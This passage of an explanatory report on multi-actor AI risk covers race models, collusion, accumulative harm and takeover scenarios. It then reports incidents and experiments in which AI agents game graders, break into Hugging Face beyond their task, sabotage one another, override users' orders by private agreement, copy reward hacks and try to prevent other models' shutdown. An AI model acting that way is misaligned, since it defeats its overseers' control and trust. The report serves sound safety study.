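| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams are ignorant of everyone's capability. Which of the other two cases is riskier depends on the parameter values, and public knowledge can be the safer of the two when enmity and µ are both low. Extra teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

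The model's most important assumption is that nobody builds a second AI and only the winner's safety level matters. So although the race has several actors, the disaster has a single source, and the model depends on the same decisive lead as the case for planning around a single source. If coming second were nearly as good as winning, teams would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But several teams would then build AIs, and each AI could cause a separate disaster, which the model doesn't count.

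The model also assumes that every safety precaution slows a team down. Some do, such as a month of testing before release, but making a model follow instructions reliably may also help a developer sell more of it. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, treats the race to the bottom as a real danger but notes later policy research that also found precedents for races to the top. Teams in the model also judge the risk correctly, whereas a team that wrongly thought its AI was safe would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

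Finally, the teams cannot make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recommend changing that by building trust between teams, sharing technology or merging teams. They note that secrecy can reduce the risk in their model but makes trust harder to build. The model's lesson about incentives is sounder than its percentages, which depend on invented values of µ and e. A developer with many close rivals bears only part of the expected harm from its own carelessness.

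### AIs with conflicting aims

AI systems can also do harm by interacting with one another, even if each does what its owner wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In one test, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the agents failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations after this training, compared with 2 of 40 before it.

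Conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but aren't completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome that could have been better for somebody without being worse for anybody else. This includes war and overfishing, both of which AI agents have produced in simulations. A milder example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The user gains a little convenience, while the restaurants turn other customers away and are left with empty tables.

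Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. For example, different shops' pricing programs may keep prices high together when customers need them to compete, and they may learn to do this without exchanging messages. Collusion also threatens safety methods in which one AI checks another's work, because the checker might help hide the problems it finds.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The hotels in the table are invented.

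| Risk factor | How it leads to failure | How it might look in a town of rival hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they misjudge or deceive one another | One agent hides how many rooms are empty, and a deal that would have suited both sides falls through |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection changes how the whole group behaves | One agent passes on a false report of a strike, and every hotel cancels its deliveries |
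| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of people who use agents, favours bad behaviour | Owners keep replacing honest agents with pushier ones that sell more rooms |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops | Two pricing agents copy and exceed each other's increases until a room costs more than a car |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe, or they make promises too rigid to break | Two hotels could save money by sharing a laundry, but neither agent can show that it will pay |
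| Emergent agency | Harmless agents together gain abilities or goals that none had alone | One agent knows guests' addresses and another their travel dates, so together they know which homes are empty |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attackers | A thief who fools one agent gains the trust of all its partners |

The factors overlap, and the list may be incomplete. Several can operate together. Hammond and colleagues attribute the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices, to network effects and destabilising dynamics. Assessors can use the list to check for problems they have missed, but it gives no probabilities. The main lesson is that aligning each agent with its owner would not be enough, since the owners may be rivals.

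### Why there may be many specialised agents

These dangers grow with the number of interacting agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect a great many. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task humans routinely perform. It suggests that AGI could first appear in a group of agents, none of which could do all those tasks alone, rather than in a single system.

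For most tasks, the argument goes, the most capable model's extra quality isn't worth the price, so businesses buy a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if the best models become cheap, specialised ones may still cost slightly less. Demand therefore supports many narrow agents, and developers focus on software that sends each task to the right one.

A group of AI agents that divide up a task can do more than any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent directs the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. None of the four can analyse a company's finances alone. With enough agents and skills, the same arrangement might be able to do everything people can do, which Tomašev and colleagues call "patchwork AGI".

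How soon networks of AI agents become highly capable depends on transaction costs, the expense and trouble of setting agents up and connecting them. If these stay high, few agents will work together. If common communication standards bring them close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can develop safeguards for it. One better program for assigning tasks might also suddenly and greatly improve what the existing agents can do together. People might not notice at first, since there would be no single new system to test.

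Part of this case rests on the uneven skills of single models. Tomašev and colleagues judged that no single model had come close to the full range of human skills, but that judgement becomes weaker with each more capable model. The argument from price should last longer, but a company may pay more for one general model to avoid managing five narrow ones and finding out which of them made a mistake.

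A network of many agents may also contain only one independent source. If one program sets the objective and assigns every task, the network acts as a unit, much as a company does, and an assessor should count one actor. If the agents buy and sell services for their own purposes, as people do in a market, the assessor should count many. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both cases. They add that the agents may be copies of one base model, which they see as an advantage because it would help the group work together. A defender would also face agents that shared the same flaws.

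### Harm with no single culprit

Critch describes several ways AI might cause human extinction without any one person or machine being the cause. In the main story, rival companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it. The automated firms then trade mostly with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow. They sell people goods so cheaply that nobody has grounds to sue. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

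Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and keep up, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than just one member. In the same way, correcting or closing one company would leave the competitive pressure on the others unchanged, so Critch wants people to reduce that pressure as well as align each AI.

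But the companies' owners need air too, so it is hard to see why they would let AIs that served them use it up. One possibility is that the AIs don't serve them. Critch does say that the firms' true objectives are opaque products of their training, and in that case the story is largely about misalignment at many companies at once. Competition itself is the danger only under a second explanation, in which each firm does a little of the damage and keeps all of the profit. Its owners may then approve every step, as the owners of fishing boats do while the fish run out.

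*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative one starts with smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Similarly, individual greenhouse gas emissions are minor, but together they may change the climate irreversibly.

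Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a "perfect storm" in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance has destroyed trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems need be fatal alone, but trouble in the economy spreads to politics and the armed forces, and each failure makes the next more likely.

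Bales breaks a similar threat model into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum, and that total will be catastrophic. The second claim is the most important. An attack on a hospital, for instance, is worse if false advice has led people to stop believing official advice about where else to go. The attackers and the people spreading the false advice may act independently and never have heard of each other, but the effects of their actions still interact.

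Neither paper gives a probability. Bales argues only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out benefits such as better defences against hacking. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, and without a threshold, almost any bad news can seem to confirm that society is weakening. An assessor can make the claim testable by choosing something to measure, such as how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks. If recovery times fell for several years while attacks increased, that would be evidence against the claim.

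### Would rival AIs restrain one another?

Some people think that divided power offers protection too. An AI that cannot defeat all its rivals may do better by trading with them than by fighting. Trade needs rules against theft and violence, and those rules might also cover people. Rivals would also have a reason to expose any AI that tried to seize power, since they would lose if it succeeded. A society of AIs might cope with a few dangerous members the way a city copes with criminals, provided most of the others upheld the law.

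*Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes this case partly by describing the risks of putting all the most capable AI in one place. It warns that this would create a single point of failure, where one accident could be catastrophic, and an irresistible target for attackers. One organisation would also test its AI less thoroughly than a community of outsiders could, so a deceptive system would be more likely to fool it. And if a single project looked likely to take over the world, rival powers might attack first. The essay argues only that a multipolar world deserves more attention, and it concedes that such a world has its own dangers, including more people able to launch civilisation-threatening attacks.

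However, AIs could restrain one another completely and still exclude people from their agreement. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. The organisations remain at peace, but humanity still dies out. Laws tend to protect those who can offer something in return or retaliate, and people could do less of either once AIs no longer depended on them.

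AIs that resemble one another may also reach agreement easily. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning from decision theory in which an agent facing a near-copy of itself assumes the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperates because it expects cooperation in return. Copies that reasoned this way might avoid a war without communicating, but they might join a conspiracy just as easily.

If no bargain holds, bystanders may suffer. Critch imagines two countries, each with an AI system that watches the other's weapons and is ready to retaliate with everything it has. These threats keep both countries from attacking until one system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. Putting people in charge of the decision to retaliate doesn't help if they rely on the same faulty report. Competition could also push an AI to act sooner, because an AI that expects stronger rivals next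 year has a reason to try to seize power now, even with poor odds. People might then get some warning from failed attempts, but they would also face more of them.

Mutual restraint requires that the rivals survive long enough to restrain anybody. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of whether they would. They assume that the first powerful AI will attack all the others as soon as it can. It ends up alone if

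attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the first AI has won long before the second exists.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with several AIs would be safer, but they tentatively argue that attacks will probably take less time than either the lag or the defence. Their model therefore tends to predict the outcome they consider less safe. It also assumes that the first AI wants to attack, which people who rely on trade deny.

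Restraint between AIs is most plausible while they still need people and the rules between them also forbid harming people. Because having several AIs is not a safeguard by itself, an assessor who wants to count their restraint as one should be able to say which actor would stop which other, and why that would protect anyone else.

### Ten AIs, each with a one-in-ten chance

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one AI or several will shape the future. They prefer several, and they explain why with a thought experiment. Suppose that each powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If there are very many, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak up for people. They think humanity is more likely to survive in the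 second case, perhaps as a junior member of a coalition, in the way that small states gain influence through alliances.

If ten AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the probability that at least one is aligned is about 65 per cent. The probability that all ten are aligned is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

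If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is 65 per cent. Ten AIs are therefore far safer than one if a single aligned AI is enough to protect people. But if a single misaligned AI is enough to cause a disaster, ten are almost certain to cause one. The answer still depends on which assumption holds when each AI's chance of alignment is 90 per cent. At least one of the ten would then almost certainly be aligned, but the chance that all ten are aligned is only 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single AI.

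Between the extremes, people might need a certain number of aligned AIs to be safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" without saying how large it is, but whether several AIs are safer than one depends on its size. If safety takes two aligned AIs out of ten, the chance of being safe is 26 per cent, which is still higher than with a single AI. If it takes three, the chance is 7 per cent, which is lower. The required number matters even more in larger populations. Among a thousand independent AIs, the number of aligned ones will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, so people would almost certainly be safe if 50 were enough and almost certainly be unsafe if they needed 200.

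The number of aligned AIs needed to contain a misaligned one probably depends on the harm. A few could be enough to contain a hacker, since they might find and repair weaknesses in software before it could exploit them all. They could do much less about a contagious disease once someone had released it. An assessor can therefore reasonably want more AIs when planning for cyberattacks but fewer when planning for pandemics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AIs could make people a "civilian casualty". They say that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer.

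All these figures assume independence. If the ten AIs were trained the same way and either all turned out well or all turned out badly, there would be a 10 per cent chance that every one was aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none was. Together they would be as dangerous as a single AI in this respect. Someone who hopes that one good AI will save people should therefore want developers to use different methods, though someone who fears that one bad AI will be enough to harm them has less reason to want that.

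### What a multi-actor threat model must specify

An assessment should state the types of actors as well as their number, since a thousand lone criminals and a thousand companies have different means and respond to different pressures. For misuse, it should count the people who would make a serious attempt, who are a small fraction of the model's users. For a race, it should count the developers close enough to the lead to affect one another's decisions. A range is enough if the exact number is unknown. If harm builds up with no culprit, the assessor should name the process that drives it and ask whether that process would continue if any one company dropped out.

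How often each actor tries matters as much as how many actors there are. A thousand guests who each make one false refund claim a year make as many claims as ten guests who each make a hundred, but banning ten guests would stop all the claims in the second case and very few in the first. Actors may also learn from failure, which would make the tenth attempt more dangerous than the first. A developer that takes a risk with every new model is also making repeated attempts, even though it hopes each time that nothing will go wrong.

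The threat model should also cover how the actors affect one another. They may ignore, copy, fight or help each other, and the relationship may change once one of them pulls ahead. If the assessor expects rivals to hold each other back, they should include that assumption and the reason for it. They should also include any ways separate harms might combine, as when false advice makes an attack on a hospital worse.

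It is easy to overlook what separate actors have in common. Agents with different owners may use the same base model, and malicious users who have never met may all benefit from one flaw in its safeguards. The Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that such links are hard to see because agents with a common weakness all give the same confident answer when they fail together, which looks like agreement. Suppose five hotels each use an agent to check the others' refunds, and all five approve a false claim. The owners may think they have five independent opinions, but they may have only one if every agent runs on the same model.

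## Evidence on whether copies of one model act together

Copies of one model can all approve the same false refund without interacting, simply because they share a flaw. To count them as one actor, an assessor needs evidence that they adjust to one another and work towards the same end. The GTG-1002 campaign doesn't show whether copies would do this by themselves, because people supplied the plan. In two incidents in July 2026, copies worked together without being asked, but in experiments published soon afterwards, other copies split into factions or sabotaged one another.

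### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help there, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

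METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board by 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

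The agents were trying to get a passing mark. They worked out the hidden strings within hours, but expected the grader to check how each agent had obtained its string and fail any that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed immediately. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to learn how the grading worked, and some searched Hugging Face for clues. On 10 July, an agent posted working login details for the site. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

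METR used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Of the 100, 97 gave learning about the grader or gaining access to it as a reason, and 89 gave finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most therefore joined because they wanted the same thing for themselves, but the agents also divided up the work.

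### Division of labour without a chief

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second copy with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first handed over its notes. METR calls the second copy PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate rather than "own everything" and sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents, many of which passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big].

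But PHASEONE[big] was not in command. While it was active, it sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and other agents directed the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, under which an agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped answering and the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then uploaded a backup. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent.

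It is unclear whether removing the leaders would have stopped the group. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. They included all eleven agents that METR's AI had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and the attack then faded. But the loss of the coordinators may not be why it faded, since a large share of the ordinary members stopped too and the search had found little about the grader. By the next day, an agent outside those eleven was coordinating a new effort against one of OpenAI's own systems.

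On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI replaced the shared system and so erased a message board that previous agents had been using. Two days later, agents in a new batch set up another. Five hours after that, PHASEONE10841 started the main board without knowing about either of the earlier boards. Removing the organisers, or even the whole group, would therefore have stopped the organising only briefly, because the next batch was likely to start again. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

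### Sacrifices, quarrels and refusals

Agents volunteered for some of the group's experiments even though these could leave them with no chance of passing their own tests. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer's own score was already lost and that the result could help hundreds of others. The volunteer's written reasoning suggests that it went ahead. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, also agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to. METR noticed no agents that benefited from the shared work while leaving it to others.

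These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers thought the grader would fail them anyway, so they believed they had almost nothing to lose. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments called off its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the danger to its task too great. The agents were generous, but this is weak evidence that they would have put the group first if it meant giving up something they valued.

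The agents also got in one another's way. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found its work overwritten after it had asked others to hold off, and suspected that a reckless or hostile agent was responsible. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys so that readers could confirm who wrote them, a check that parts of a single mind would not need.

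Refusals were rare. One agent decided that what it saw on the board was malicious and kept away. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued with the rest of the attack. When one agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one of these reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it.

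### The agents that never found the board

The figure of over 90 per cent describes a small and unusual group. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the board. Most of those that did had impossible tasks and had already started looking for ways to cheat, and the 533 had then spent hours alongside others doing the same. A copy with a solvable task might have declined an invitation to join. But the agents that never used the board can't be counted as refusing, since most of them probably never saw it.

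METR's counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from searches of the records, and METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them. Its findings about the agents' motives and its ranking of coordinators are less certain, because many of the transcripts were millions of words long and METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR warns that Sol made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Copies of Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that Sol deliberately deceived it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although METR found only small trials of this.

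Training may explain some of the cooperation. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks, is a major reason they defer to one another. He would find this less worrying than if the agents had learned in training that cooperating helps with almost any goal. A developer could presumably change a habit of obeying other agents, whereas a general strategy for achieving goals would be harder to remove without making the model less useful.

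### Notes left for later copies

The other July incident, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one security challenge 122 times, and agents overstepped its limits in 10 runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Anderson identifies the agents that coordinated across runs as copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

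This is coordination by the definition used here, since one agent proposed a shared effort and others acted on it, but the scale was much smaller than at OpenAI. Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the runs and overstepped the limits in nine, and most of the trouble came from one persistent agent. An agent can also use an account it finds without caring about whoever left it. As in ExploitGym, some of the agents had reason to think they could not succeed by permitted means, here because of a mistake in their instructions. AISI adds that others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

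### A hundred copies of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which The Indian Express dates to 3 September 2026, describes a much less united group. The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each agent had its own mathematical persona and could use a message board, direct messages and a shared library. The instructions encouraged collaboration and forbade cheating.

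In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program that let false proofs pass. The system automatically filed every accepted proof in the library, so other agents came across the false proofs and learned to exploit the flaw. Within half an hour, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 |
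|---|---|
| Cheated and dismissed the rules outright | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Audited proofs, warned others or protested | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

Of the agents that noticed, 24 protested and 14 cheated. Some protesters organised a boycott, and others asked for the cheats to lose their credit. One confirmed that the flaw was real, reported it without using it and then left. The agents sent complaints to an address they thought was the organisers', but nobody read the complaints until the experiment was over.

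Several differences could explain why so many agents objected here and so few did in July. The models were different, and the personas may have made the Gemini copies more varied. The rules also gave honest agents a reason to object, because each problem went to whoever submitted first and every false proof left the others one fewer to solve. On OpenAI's board, one agent's successful cheat did not hurt the others and might have helped them. DeepMind also put all 100 agents on the board, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly found theirs while trying to cheat. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. Still, an assessor who treated the Gemini copies as one hostile actor would have overlooked 24 agents that were trying to report the problem.

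### Three copies with incompatible orders

The conflict over a shared body of code, mentioned earlier, comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to convert the same program, but each was told to convert it into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

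Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two oldest models Anthropic names in this experiment, either the conflict ended with one copy locking the others out or time ran out first. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 usually resolved the conflict within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, although in some runs with the two Mythos models, one copy won by force before relenting.

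This is the clearest evidence here that orders alone can turn copies with identical weights against one another.

The truces could support either side of the argument. In many of them, the copies apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in, which is what a manager would want. But in several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest between their programming languages, and the losers then gave up the task their users had set. In effect, they made a binding agreement among themselves that overrode their users' orders. They still bargained as separate parties. The copy working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust.

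### The same choice without a plan

Copies can also behave alike without agreeing to. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. They did not need to coordinate, because the same model and much the same instructions were a common cause of their choices. Removing one of the 18 would not have changed the name that the other 17 chose.

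Copies of a model can appear to be attacking a system together when they are not. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with requests when they had no other way of coordinating. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. No agent was directing the others, so the remedy was to change the system or the instructions.

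The pricing experiment is harder to classify. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, their prices still matched to the penny. Identical agents might arrive at the same price separately, as 18 agents did when they chose the same branch name, so equal prices alone don't prove collusion. But Anthropic reports that the sellers matched prices by reading a public list, so they were responding to one another. An assessor could check this by changing one seller's price for an unrelated reason. If the others follow, they are coordinating, even without sending messages.

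Similarity doesn't always help copies cooperate. Anthropic had agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. This counts against a simple version of the argument, described by Hammond and colleagues, that an agent will cooperate with a near-copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does.

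Copies of most of the models tested also had trouble pooling what they knew, which they would have to do to resemble Sotala's one AI with many parts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and divided the facts so that those all four agents shared favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes, while groups of other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent.

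### Misalignment that spreads without a lasting aim

Anderson argues that copies of a model can become dangerous together without sharing the constant hidden aim that people who expect AI to seize power usually imagine. The misconduct of OpenAI's agents, for example, grew out of a situation in which they were trying to pass a particular test. In his view, when one copy misbehaves in some situation, others in the same situation are likely to follow, either because they see what it is doing or because something in their surroundings affects them all. A large group could then suddenly become dangerous even if tests of individual copies had never found a lasting hostile aim, so a developer could not rely on such tests to show that its model is safe.

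Experiments on copying support part of this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' work, which showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result. The table gives the share of agents that cheated. All the agents ran on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

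| Situation | After seeing an accepted cheat | Without seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | 94% | 4% |
| New problem, same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

One example can strongly affect copies that otherwise follow the rules (first row), but little of the effect survives in a fresh copy (last row). Both results fit Anderson's view that misconduct can spread without a lasting shared aim.

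Loyalty to the group seems to play only a small part in the copying. When Vaid presented the cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it. When he presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 still did. Agents also copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. The agents seem to have learned mainly that a cheat existed and what it looked like, although labeling it as accepted by the system made copying much more common.

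Vaid's results also show that the spread has limits. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, cheating passed between neighbours on one problem, but on another, none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule. Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent had warned its teammates about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of them cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the record already marked the cheat as accepted. This may partly explain why the protests in DeepMind's study failed, since its library contained only accepted proofs. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task, so nobody yet knows how often such a chain would start in ordinary work.

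Anderson acknowledges that the July attack is imperfect evidence for his argument. The agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have given them an excuse rather than corrupted them. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. He is still right to warn that a test that finds no lasting aim in single copies doesn't show that a group of them will behave well. The evidence for a sudden turn by a very large group is weaker, because the attackers in July were a small share of the agents running and some models seem to resist bad examples.

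A group like this can also outlast its members if its records survive. METR mentions agents that rediscovered OpenAI's board after 13 July and adopted the earlier agents' system of signatures. Replacing the agents with fresh copies is therefore a weak remedy if the new copies can read what the old ones wrote.

### When to count the copies as one

The copies had identical or nearly identical weights in all these cases, but the number of actors differed. Anthropic's three rival programming agents were three actors until they reached a truce. DeepMind's 100 agents included cheats, protesters and a majority that belonged to neither group. OpenAI's 1,200 agents were many actors that coordinated, since no single decision could redirect them all.

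For planning, though, a defender could reasonably have treated OpenAI's group as one adversary with the combined means of its members, because one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours. This approach makes sense when copies have similar tasks, can reach one another and lose nothing when another succeeds, but less so when their orders conflict or one copy's gain is another's loss. Even when it does make sense, the group has no leader whose removal would stop it, so a defender would do better to close the communication channel, delete the shared records and correct whatever in the model or the task makes each new batch organise itself.

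This evidence does not show whether more capable copies would unite to seize power. The agents in July were pursuing a test score, which all of them could have had at once, but copies that seized a country or the world's computers might have to divide control. The July agents also wrote down their reasoning and seldom tried to hide from people. Copies that had a lasting aim and waited for an opportunity might leave no such trace, so the lack of any sign of a lasting aim in these records is weak evidence that no model has one.

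The results for newer models are also mixed. Mythos 5 was better than the older models at making peace and pooling facts, and both skills would also help copies conspire. Anderson expects groups of misaligned agents to become more ambitious as models improve, because the agents attempting the most will most need help. He concedes that OpenAI's group gives mixed support for this, since it never moved on from its test. Anthropic doubts that greater intelligence naturally leads to coordination, and in its experiments the more capable models were sometimes quicker to use force. In Vaid's experiments, nearly every copy of one model cheated when given the same accepted cheat that no copy of another model used. An assessor should therefore test each new model rather than assume that its copies will behave like those of the last.

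## Evidence on different models and on how many actors are dangerous

Rival developers train their models separately, so the behavior of copies of one model is weak evidence of whether different models would work together. According to Redwood Research, more than one model took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, but the agents all came from tests that OpenAI was running. Most of the evidence about models from different developers comes from experiments, some testing whether one model will help another and others testing whether both make the same mistakes. An assessor also needs to know how many developers, states and criminals have a dangerous model, since a threat model with a thousand actors is no use if only three of them could do serious harm.

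### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that AI models will try to prevent people from shutting down other AI models. The researchers call this peer preservation. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes their tests of seven models from six developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The three Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The conference version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5.

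The researchers gave each model a routine job at a fictional company and did not tell it to protect anything. Doing the job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, the model had to grade 20 of the other model's answers, which the researchers had made bad enough to fail. It was told that the company would retire the other model if the score was too low. In another, it had to delete files from a server that was about to close and that held the other model's weights. The researchers also gave the model information about how well the two had worked together in the past, summed up in a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

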